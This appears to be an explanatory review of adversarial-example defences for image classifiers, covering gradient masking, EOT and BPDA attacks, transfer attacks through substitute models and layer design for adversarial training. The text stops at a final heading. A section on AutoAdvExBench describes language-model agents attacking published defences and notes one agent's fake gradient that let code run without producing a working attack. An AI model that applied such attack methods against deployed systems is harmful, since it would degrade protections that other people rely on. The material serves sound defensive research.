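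AutoAttack's random mode uses 20 draws per step, which can be too few. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested AutoAttack on defences that transform the image at random. It did much worse than a plain EOT attack, and its random mode did worse than its standard version. *DRIFT* (2025) varied the number of draws used to attack its own random defence. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 points of the drop came between 10 and 20 draws, so more draws might well have lowered accuracy further.

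A layer can also combine randomness with gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a random defence that merges several predictions with an operation called CrossMax. The defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Because CrossMax masked the gradient, the attackers left it out when computing perturbations with PGD and EOT, then tested those perturbations on the full defence. Accuracy fell to around 20–30%.

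Even a perfect average over the random draws may not give the best attack on a single draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies defences that clean images with a generative model, argues that EOT is a transfer attack from the averaged network to the defender's actual draw. In its measurements, averaging raised the correlation between the attacker's gradient and the gradient for a new draw only from 0.08 to 0.17. An attacker who knew the draw would do better, so it is fair to object to calling EOT's result a worst case. But a defender who can keep the draws secret does gain some protection from them.

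The gain shrinks if the attacker can try again. An adversarial example that works on one draw in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one random classifier that misclassified even unmodified images on 5–10% of draws, so submitting the same image repeatedly was enough to produce an error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for its robustness. It advises designers to avoid randomness wherever they can, both in use and in testing.

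## Why do these defences often stop black-box attacks but not white-box ones?

Two effects explain most of the gaps between black-box and white-box results, and neither removes any adversarial examples. First, changing a layer can shift the directions in which a network is most sensitive. Perturbations computed on another network then fail, but an attacker with the weights can compute new ones that work. Second, a layer can mask the gradient, so that an ordinary white-box attack fails while a black-box attack that does not use the layer's gradient may succeed.

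### Perturbations that miss

The weighted sum of 3,072 inputs shows how a shift in direction can stop one attacker and not another. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move the sum by 0.96. A transfer attacker has to use the signs of a substitute's weights instead. Each sign that matches moves the sum the right way, and each one that doesn't moves it back. If a share $p$ of the signs match, the total shift is

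$$\varepsilon m n\,(2p-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of the weights.

Suppose an image lies half a unit from the threshold and 80% of the signs match. The transferred perturbation moves the sum by 0.58 and flips the label. The defender then retrains the network with a new layer, and the match drops to 70%. The same attack now moves the sum by only 0.39 and fails. The network is still as fragile as before, because a perturbation built from its own signs moves the sum by 0.96.

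The guided denoiser from 2017 is the clearest real example, since it worked well until Athalye and Carlini computed the perturbations with the denoiser included. Adversarially trained networks benefit from the same effect, in addition to their real robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost little accuracy when the attack came from a substitute trained on clean images, more when the substitute was an adversarially trained copy, and most under white-box PGD. Although the white-box attack also took more steps, the attacks did more damage the closer the attacker's network was to the target.

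### Attacks that lack a gradient

An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so having the weights can never be a disadvantage. If a white-box attack does less damage than a black-box one, the attacker has picked a poor white-box attack. This happened with thermometer encoding and adversarial training, where perturbations from another network did more damage than the designers' own white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore suggest trying score-based and decision-based attacks even when the weights are available, if the loss is hard to differentiate.

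Three kinds of attack together can usually separate the possible explanations:

| What the layer does | Ordinary PGD | Perturbations from another network | PGD adapted to the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the sensitive directions | Succeeds | Often fail | Succeeds |
| Masks the gradient | Fails | Often succeed | Succeeds |
| Removes adversarial examples | Succeeds less often | Succeed less often | Succeeds less often |

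A layer can both shift the adversarial directions and mask the gradient. The two simpler attacks may then fail, so that only the adapted attack exposes the weakness.

Query attacks work on the defended network itself, so a shift in direction doesn't stop them. But they rely on the output responding to small changes in the input, and channel-wise activation suppressing probably resisted NAttack only because its scores barely changed. Random layers also hinder these attacks, because noise in the scores hides the effect of each small change. A failed query attack is therefore weak evidence that either kind of layer is robust, and these layers are also the hardest to test in other ways.

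### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues sorted obfuscated gradients into three types, each of which attackers get around differently. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a layer isn't differentiable or because of numerical errors. Rounded activations, thermometer encoding and k-WTA all produce them. Attackers usually use BPDA against these defences, though they broke k-WTA by averaging over many gradients. Stochastic gradients come from random layers, such as activation pruning and noise injection, and attackers use EOT against them.

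Exploding or vanishing gradients mostly come from defences that run a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. This loop is effectively a very deep network, and backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all its passes. Over fifty passes, the gradient shrinks to about $10^{-15}$ of its original size if each pass halves it, or grows more than 600 million times larger if each pass multiplies it by 1.5.

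The remedy here is a change of variable. Suppose a loop $g$ cleans each image before classification. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ with

$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for all } z,$$

and then searches over $z$ instead of over the pixels. The loop leaves every image $h(z)$ as it is, so the attacker can leave the loop out when computing the gradient. If the loop moves each image to the nearest one that a generative model can produce, for example, the generative model itself can serve as $h$.

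The saturating networks of 2017 don't fit neatly into one type, because their gradients vanished and were then rounded to zero, a numerical error.

Masking was typical of published defences at the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks within the original papers' perturbation budgets reduced six of these seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy when they were used without adversarial training. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, but Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle gives no protection and that imperfections in the actual system hindered the best attack.

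The other two defences were forms of adversarial training with usable gradients. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the other kept only 15% at half that budget. So a defence with a usable gradient is easier to test, but not necessarily effective.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five kinds of result that suggest masking. Each one is something that a sound attack should not produce:

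| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | Extra knowledge can't make the best attack worse |
| An attack with no budget still fails on some images | With unlimited changes, any image can become a picture of something else |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |
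| A larger budget doesn't help the attacker | Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one |

Several of the layers above show these signs. PGD did less damage than FGSM to networks with rounded activations and learned thresholds. The 30-million-step attack on a saturating network failed even though it apparently had no limit on the total change. PGD would also fail against a layer with a gradient of exactly zero, however large a change it was allowed, because it would never leave its starting point.

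The signs are easy to check for, and a designer who finds one should build a better attack before reporting any accuracy. A designer who finds none has a harder problem.

### Why passing the checks proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that treated the list as a complete test anyway, and say this had become common by 2022. Their counterexample was parametric noise injection, which shows none of the five signs but loses its whole advantage over a plain network under PGD with EOT.

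Noise defences probably pass the first check for gradient masking because the usual signs indicate a gradient that fails badly, whereas noise makes the gradient only partly wrong. On the ResNet-50 with one noise level per layer and a budget of 4/255, FGSM left 71.24% accuracy and ten-step PGD left about eleven points less, so more steps did more damage, as expected without masking. PGD draws fresh noise at every step, and some of it cancels out over ten steps. That is enough for PGD to beat FGSM, but finding the worst perturbations required EOT.

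Popovic and colleagues' results for a vision transformer show how easily a slightly weaker test could have pointed the other way. Here EOT averaged five gradients, and the noise was again at one level per layer:

| Budget and network | FGSM (with EOT if noisy) | Ten-step PGD (with EOT if noisy) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, no noise | 53.27% | 42.33% |
| 2/255, with noise | 54.40% | 40.60% |
| 4/255, no noise | 39.98% | 27.24% |
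| 4/255, with noise | 41.56% | 25.90% |

The noise seems to help by one or two points under FGSM, even with EOT, but it does harm under PGD. Someone who tested the defence only with FGSM and EOT would have concluded that it worked. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list of checks, but say that even this may not catch every case.

A white-box attack can also fail even with accurate gradients, because a high value of the loss it maximizes doesn't always mean a wrong label. For example, an attack might push an image's features as far as possible from where they began, but only move them deeper into the same class. It would then fail even if it maximized the loss perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in several evaluations and call such a loss inconsistent.

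Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Passing a fixed list of checks can't prove that every attack will fail.

### What a transfer test measures

Designers often add a transfer attack to their tests as an independent check, since it doesn't use the defended network's gradient. It helps to expose gradient masking, but it is much weaker evidence that the network is robust, because the result depends on the attacker's substitute model and how the attacker uses it.

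Mahmood and colleagues ran the same transfer attacks on an undefended network, a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10. Their substitute was a much smaller network with four convolutional layers, trained on the ordinary training images and labels. The strongest attack was the momentum iterative method (MIM), a method similar to PGD in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. MIM left the ResNet-56 with 38.4% accuracy, compared with 45.5% under PGD.

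Images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on a substitute network left an undefended target with 92.3% accuracy. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the substitute, so its images lie only just across the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Although it is among the best white-box attacks, a designer who used it for the transfer test could have reported more than 90% robust accuracy for a network with no defence.

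The sensible measure of a defence is therefore its gain over an undefended network under the same attack, which Mahmood and colleagues report. They also gave the attacker a better substitute model.

### Training the substitute on the defence's own labels

In the adaptive version of the attack, the attacker has some of the original training images but ignores their labels. The attacker sends the images to the defended network and trains a substitute network on the labels it returns. The attacker then moves each image a short way along the sign of the substitute's gradient, adds the new images to the set, asks the defended network for labels again and retrains the substitute. Each repetition doubles the set. After four rounds of training, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the defended network.

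An attack through a substitute model is adaptive in a limited sense. The substitute learns to copy the defended network, including any decision boundaries the defence has shifted, but the attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works.

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences this way on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They excluded adversarial training to see what each defence did alone, and query attacks because even slight randomness can defeat such attacks. Only two of the nine defences change the network's activations: k-WTA, and a method based on error-correcting codes that replaces the softmax at the output. The others mostly transform the image, combine several networks or reject suspicious inputs. The study did not test the denoising, image-comparing or saturating layers described above, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

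For k-WTA, the accuracies under untargeted MIM on CIFAR-10 were:

| Substitute's training data | Undefended ResNet-56 | ResNet-56 with k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| All training images, original labels | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 1% of images, labels from the target | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% of images, labels from the target | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% of images, labels from the target | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% of images, labels from the target | 39.2% | 14.9% |
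| All images, labels from the target | 25.9% | 13.5% |

With the original labels, perturbations from an ordinary ReLU substitute did the same damage to the networks with and without k-WTA, so k-WTA can't have shifted the sensitive directions much. This result contradicts its designers' claim that k-WTA resists transfer attacks better than ReLU does. It also suggests that k-WTA's apparent white-box robustness came from the masked gradient alone.

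Once the substitute learned from the target's own labels, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 13.5%, though training on the extra images may explain part of the drop. When the attacker had a quarter or more of the training images, k-WTA did considerably worse than no defence. Mahmood and colleagues attributed this to its clean accuracy, which was about five points lower because they had built the two networks in different software. That can't fully explain gaps of 24 to 26 points. The results would fit Tramèr and colleagues' earlier suspicion that the jumps in a k-WTA network create errors close to ordinary images, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The gap was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 6.3% for k-WTA and 11.1% for the undefended network when the attacker had all the training images.

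Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points on each dataset, whichever attack Mahmood and colleagues used. Twenty-five points is a lot compared with the roughly three that denoising blocks added under white-box attack. But some of the seven gained far less than 25, and the ensemble method and k-WTA often did worse than the undefended network.

The exceptions all reduced clean accuracy substantially. A statistical test for adversarial inputs gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 under MIM with all the training images, but lost 21 points on clean images. Random image transformations gained up to 39.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and lost 15 on clean images. Buffer Zones had the best result on both datasets. In this defence, several networks receive differently transformed copies of the image, and the system rejects any input on which they disagree. It kept 92.6% on CIFAR-10 in the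 test where k-WTA kept 13.5%, but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Mahmood, van Dijk and a third member of the team had designed Buffer Zones for this kind of attacker, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Rejection may help partly by leaving the attacker with less data. A rejected image comes back without a usable label, and Mahmood and colleagues' attacker discards it. They leave open whether a cleverer attacker could learn something from the rejections.

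### Handing the attack to a language model

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of papers that tested their defence with an adaptive attack rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But these attacks were often too weak, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by breaking thirteen defences. A good adaptive attack takes an expert time to develop, and few experts want to do this for one defence after another.

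*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples. It includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidied-up ones from a self-study course. For each, an agent (a language model that can edit files and run code) had to perturb 1,000 images within a fixed budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). An attack counted as successful if it brought accuracy below half of the clean accuracy.

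Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded against 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. The slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 18 exercises but only about half as many research implementations as Claude 3.7. These figures date from March 2025, and language models have become far better programmers since then, so the figures are a poor guide to what an agent could do now and are of less lasting interest than where the agents got stuck.

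The agents worked in four stages, as a human attacker would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. It built a working FGSM attack on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11. Many failures were unrelated to the defences' robustness. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

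Gradient masking caused other failures. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that added up the pixels. This let the code run but gave the attack no direction to follow. Carlini and colleagues report that the model never found the right fix when an obfuscated gradient kept PGD from making progress. Masked gradients made automated attacks fail in early 2025, much as they had made human designers' tests fail in 2018.

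But k-WTA was easy to attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%, and three other models reduced it to between 8% and 10%. Tramèr and colleagues had published an attack on k-WTA five years earlier, so the models may have seen that attack in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that such exposure matters much in general, because giving an agent the published attack paper hardly raised its success rate.

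A failed automated attack is very weak evidence that a defence works. The only agent that produced an attack on the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence left it with 83.7% accuracy, but human attackers had already reduced its accuracy far below that. Successful attacks also need careful interpretation, because Carlini and colleagues had to simplify some defences or guess their settings. They ask readers not to treat a success as a definitive break.

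The benchmark required attacks on TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to reduce accuracy below 42.7%, but the best attack left it at 57.2%. If the network's real robust accuracy is above 42.7%, no attack can succeed, so a perfect score on the benchmark is probably out of reach.

Even so, the automated attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A designer can therefore run one before publishing and ask an expert to examine only the defences that survive.

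### When black-box resistance is worth having

Resistance to black-box attacks has some value if the attacker lacks the weights and can't build a close copy of the network. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, the undefended network kept 79.3% accuracy against an attacker who built a copy using 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but 25.9% against one who used all of them. Keeping the training data private therefore made a difference of more than 50 points, while the k-WTA layer gave no benefit. Limiting queries should also help, because an attacker who starts with all 50,000 images needs labels for 400,000 by the fourth round, and the operator of an online service could notice or block that.

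Attackers often have a good substitute model without querying the target. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and sent the results to six commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. They had no access to the systems' weights or architectures, yet measured success rates of 22% to 100%. These systems are not the convolutional classifiers discussed here, but for those classifiers too, secret weights protect a network only to the extent that it differs from public ones. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can try an image privately first can choose the perturbations that work.

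For a system that faces this kind of attacker, a layer that makes the attacker's perturbations fail is a reasonable precaution if it barely reduces clean accuracy. Designers may fairly claim only black-box security if they say so, and Athalye and colleagues left one such defence out of their study for that reason. To support the claim, designers need to test the defence against several attack algorithms, using substitutes trained on the defence's labels, and compare the results with those for an undefended network. The claim also holds only while the defence stays secret. If the weights leak, a defence that merely shifts the sensitive directions loses all its advantage, whereas an adversarially trained network keeps its white-box accuracy.

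## Which layer choices help a network that is trained on attacks?

Adversarial training attacks the network at every step and trains it on the results, so it needs good gradients. A layer that spoils the gradient weakens the training, as happened with k-WTA and thermometer encoding. Smoother layers can strengthen it. In controlled comparisons, smooth activations, a smaller final stage and overlapping filters at the input have all raised robust accuracy. The gains under AutoAttack are mostly between half a point and four points, though a combination of changes added as much as nine points on ImageNet. Extra training data has usually added more than these layer changes.

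### Why a corner in the activation matters

ReLU's derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a unit's input is −0.01, the gradient through that unit is 0, even though a tiny change to the image would switch it on. An attack that takes one large step using this gradient doesn't account for the unit's effect once it switches on.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this jump does harm twice, once when the training procedure searches for adversarial examples and again when it updates the weights. (Xie had also led the work on denoising blocks.) To test the idea, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and changed only the derivative in the backward pass. The replacement came from a smooth relative of ReLU, the parametric softplus:

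$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

With $\alpha=10$, the derivative is 0.48 at −0.01 and 0.52 at 0.01, where ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1. This is BPDA in the hands of the defender. The network was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, trained on single-step attacks with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale and tested with 200-step PGD at the same budget:

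| Where training used the smooth derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Extra computation during training was a poor substitute for changing the layer. A second attack step added only 0.6 percentage points of robust accuracy to the ReLU network. Training for twice as long raised its clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 1.8.

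Replacing ReLU in both the forward and backward passes improved robustness further, to 38.7% with parametric softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. SiLU's 9.3-point gain in robustness didn't reduce accuracy on clean images, which was 69.7%.

These functions also differ from ReLU in letting some negative values through, but a smooth function that outputs zero for every negative input, as ReLU does, still reached 40.3%. Comparing ELU with CELU isolates the effect of the corner more clearly. ELU equals $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x-1)$ for negative ones, so it is smooth only at $\alpha=1$. Its robust accuracy was 41.1% at $\alpha=1$ and 33.2% at $\alpha=2$. CELU levels off at the same value as ELU but is smooth at every $\alpha$, and its robust accuracy was only half a point lower at $\alpha=2$ than at $\alpha=1$.

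How sharply the activation bends may also affect robustness. The largest second derivative is 2.5 for the parametric softplus above, 1 for ELU with $\alpha=1$ and 0.5 for SiLU, and robust accuracy rises as this value falls. Plain softplus is an exception, since its value is only 0.25 but it did no better than SiLU. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies this quantity directly and tests robustness with AutoAttack.

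### Is the gain real?

Xie, Tan and colleagues checked the SiLU network for gradient masking. Accuracy fell from 48.7% under five PGD steps to 43.7% under ten, 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so the attack had more or less converged. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and a budget of 16 defeated the network completely.

Parametric noise injection also passed checks of this kind, so they aren't conclusive. The backward-pass experiment is better evidence because its networks are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends. They contain nothing that could hide a gradient beyond what the baseline contains, and the best of them still gained 3.9 points.

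A smooth activation gives both the attacker and the training procedure better gradients, whereas the jumps in k-WTA gave both poor ones. The defender benefits overall because training has already used equally good gradients to find and correct the network's errors.

How large the gain is remains less certain than whether there is one. The ImageNet figures come from PGD, not AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, where Xie, Tan and colleagues used AutoAttack, softplus added 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, added 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. SiLU's training error was also 4.1 points higher, so its training had gone less well.

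Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. With a standard 100-epoch recipe, smooth activations did not beat ReLU in most combinations of dataset and network size. With 400 epochs and averaged weights, SiLU beat ReLU on CIFAR-10. It was crucial not to apply weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small, to the scale and shift in the normalization layers.

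The disagreement may arise because a single-step attack depends entirely on one gradient, while the attack in the 100-epoch recipe took seven or ten steps and could recover from a bad start. That can't be the whole explanation, since a second step did little to help the ReLU network on ImageNet.

### Controlled studies of the rest of the network

Three other studies varied the architecture while keeping the training method fixed. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied depth and width on CIFAR-10. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looked for rules that also hold on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) focused on the first layers. Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more networks than any of these three studies, over 1,200 in total.

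The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. WRN stands for WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer. The first number after WRN is the depth in layers, and the second is the width multiplier.

| Study and change | Before | After | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wang and colleagues: WRN-34-12 with a narrower last stage and wider early ones, CIFAR-10 | 51.83% | 53.46% | Equal (66M and 68M) | About doubled |
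| Huang, Lu and colleagues: redesigned WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.66% | 54.42% | Roughly halved | Equal |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues: redesigned WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 52.80% | 56.29% | Roughly halved | Equal |
| Peng and colleagues: redesigned ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.96% | 44.14% | Equal (26M) | Not reported |
| Singh and colleagues: new first layers in ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 48.6% | 49.5% | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

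The networks in the first three rows were trained with TRADES. ConvNeXt is a modernized ResNet with several features taken from vision transformers, and T is its smallest version here.

### Depth and width

A WideResNet processes an image in three stages, with feature maps of 32×32, 16×16 and then 8×8. Each stage of the standard WRN-34 has five residual blocks. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained networks with every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage, 125 in total. Parameter count did not predict robustness well. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million, and accuracy under PGD varied by about six points among networks with about 20 million. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, while the standard layout ranked 45th.

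Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For random Gaussian weights, they bounded the expected constant of an $n$-layer, fully connected network by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the spread of its weights. Cutting a layer's input and output widths to 40% multiplies its factor by √0.4, or 0.63. A similar bound holds for convolutions. Measurements on trained networks supported the idea for the last stage, where less capacity meant less magnification overall. Narrowing the first stage did not reduce the magnification of the network as a whole, and removing the last stage altogether cost two points of robust accuracy. The bound therefore suggests a direction but can't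 say how far to go.

Their final design doubles the width of the first two stages of a WRN-34-10 and narrows the third. It gained between 0.6 and 1.6 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method, over a standard network with the same number of parameters. But it needs about twice as much computation. Huang, Lu and colleagues counted 19.1 billion operations per image, compared with 9.6 billion for the standard network. This is because a convolution uses each weight once per position, so a weight in the first stage is used in 1,024 multiplications per image and one in the last stage in 64. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' own runs, the redesign had 53.23% robust accuracy and the standard network 51.97%, while a larger standard network that needs 18.6 billion operations had 52.63%. The gain therefore shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.6 when the networks use roughly equal computation.

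Huang, Lu and colleagues held computation fixed instead, and found that deep, narrow networks beat shallow, wide ones. In their best layouts, the last stage has about half as many blocks as each of the others. They also rebuilt the residual block, which added 3.7 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD on their largest network. More than half of that gain came from splitting the channels into groups and passing each group's output on to the next. With both changes, their smallest network had higher robust accuracy (54.42%) than a standard WRN-70-16 (52.80%), which needs nearly eight times as much computation.

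Peng and colleagues turned the preference for depth into a single number, the average ratio of channels $W_i$ to blocks $D_i$ over all $n$ stages but the last:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages. Dividing channels by blocks in each stage and averaging the results gives a width-to-depth ratio of 32. The best networks trained on attacks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. A redesigned ResNet-50 with 36, 72 and 140 channels and 5, 8 and 13 blocks in those stages has a ratio of 9, and it has only one block in its last stage.

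This change alone added 3.3 points under ten-step PGD on ImageNet. New first layers then added 1.0, squeeze-and-excitation blocks 1.5 and SiLU 3.2. Peng and colleagues trained each version three times, and the results varied by about 0.3 points or less. The gains overlap, however. One change to the first layers added 2.5 points by itself, while the whole set of new first layers added only 1.0 once the stages had changed. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that combining the best individual width settings could make a network less robust.

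The full redesign's 9.2-point gain under AutoAttack is the largest in any of these studies, but the redesigned network probably needs more computation. The number of parameters stayed the same, but many of them moved to earlier stages, where each one requires more operations.

### The first layers

Vision transformers usually begin by cutting the image into separate square patches, and ConvNeXt does the same with patches of 4×4 pixels. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with convolutions that shrink the image more gradually. They used two overlapping 3×3 convolutions for ConvNeXt and four for a vision transformer, whose patches are larger. With their full training recipe, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points for ConvNeXt-T and by 4.1 for a small vision transformer (44.0% to 48.1%).

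The ConvNeXt gain is too small to be sure of, because AutoAttack ran on 5,000 images, which gives each accuracy a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The comparison also slightly favours the new design, because the networks that used it had 100 extra epochs of ordinary training to adapt to their new first layers. Without any pre-training, ConvNeXt gained 0.5 points and the transformer gained 2.6.

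The new first layers helped much more against kinds of attack that the networks hadn't trained on. All of these networks trained only on perturbations with a per-pixel limit. Against perturbations limited by Euclidean length, the new layers raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%, and against those limited by the sum of all the pixel changes, they raised it from 14.9% to 24.5%. This may be the study's most useful result, because adversarial training usually protects poorly against limits not used in training.

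Peng and colleagues also found that overlapping the patches helps. With 4×4 patches, robust accuracy rose steadily as the overlap increased, from 31.7% with no overlap to 33.2% when neighbouring patches started one pixel apart.

### Squeeze-and-excitation and normalization

A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over all positions, feeds the averages through a small network and multiplies each channel by its corresponding output. It resembles channel-wise activation suppressing, but its multipliers change smoothly instead of depending on a guessed class, so ordinary PGD can follow the gradient through it.

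The evidence on these blocks conflicts. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard block lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, perhaps by suppressing or amplifying channels too strongly, but that adding a skip connection around it raises accuracy. Peng and colleagues found that the standard block helps. They attributed the difference to the reduction ratio, which sets how far the small network compresses the channel averages, and said that the earlier study had tried only a ratio of 16. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the block raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points at a ratio of 4 and by 0.5 at 16, but lowered it by 0.9 at 64. Because the block still helped at 16, the ratio doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The two studies also used different training losses.

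Normalization layers rescale features to a standard mean and spread. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that batch normalization, which computes these statistics over a batch of images, worked better than three alternatives that compute them within each image. This may hold only for ResNets, since Singh and colleagues use layer normalization, one of the alternatives, in the first layers of their ConvNeXt networks.

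### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the home page of the AutoAttack leaderboard, explains that the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts because adaptive attacks take too much time and can't be standardized. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimization loop. These rules exclude the random layers described above, rounded activations without a usable derivative, and defences that clean each image by repeated optimization.

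Some layers that make robustness hard to evaluate still qualify for RobustBench. MeanSparse has a zero derivative only inside its blocked range, so the first rule need not exclude it. A DenseNet-121 with k-WTA was on the CIFAR-10 list in late 2020 with 18.50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a different k-WTA network to 0.16%, which suggests that the listed figure is too high. RobustBench scores are most reliable for the kind of network that fills the top of the list, where the first 21 entries in late 2020 were all WideResNets.

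On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 65.87% for the leader in late 2020. In August 2023, a WRN-70-16 redesigned by Peng and colleagues took first place with 71.07%, though later entries may have surpassed it. On ImageNet, the best large model of Singh and colleagues reached 56.3% in 2023, 2.8 points more than earlier work.

### Layers compared with data and size

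Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from data. Two WRN-70-16 networks on the 2020 leaderboard, one trained with extra images and one without, had 65.87% and 57.14%. Peng and colleagues give a fuller comparison, using images from a generative model as the extra data:

| Change (CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10: one million generated images and a longer training recipe | 48.45% | 61.66% | 13.2 |
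| WRN-70-16: 50 million generated images instead of one million | 65.02% | 70.69% | 5.7 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, seven times the parameters | 61.66% | 65.02% | 3.4 |
| WRN-28-10: redesigned layers | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.5 |
| WRN-70-16: redesigned layers, with 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.4 |

For the smaller network, better layers helped as much as having seven times the parameters. For the larger one, their benefit shrank with more generated images, from 1.9 points with none to 1.3 with one million and 0.4 with 50 million.

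On ImageNet too, training matters more than the first layers. Singh and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T from 37.1% to 48.6% by starting from a network already trained on clean images, altering the training images more heavily and training for six times as many epochs. The choice of activation function may be an exception. In experiments by Xie, Tan and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with SiLU had higher robust accuracy than a ResNet-152 with ReLU (42.3% compared with 39.4%), though only under PGD.

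Automatic search is another way to find good layers, but it hasn't clearly beaten design by hand. The smallest redesigned network from Huang, Lu and colleagues had about 40% fewer parameters than AdvRush, the best of the automatically designed networks they tested at that size, and scored 1.5 points higher. More recently, *NERO-Net* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to design robust convolutional networks.

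## Can a layer come with a guarantee?

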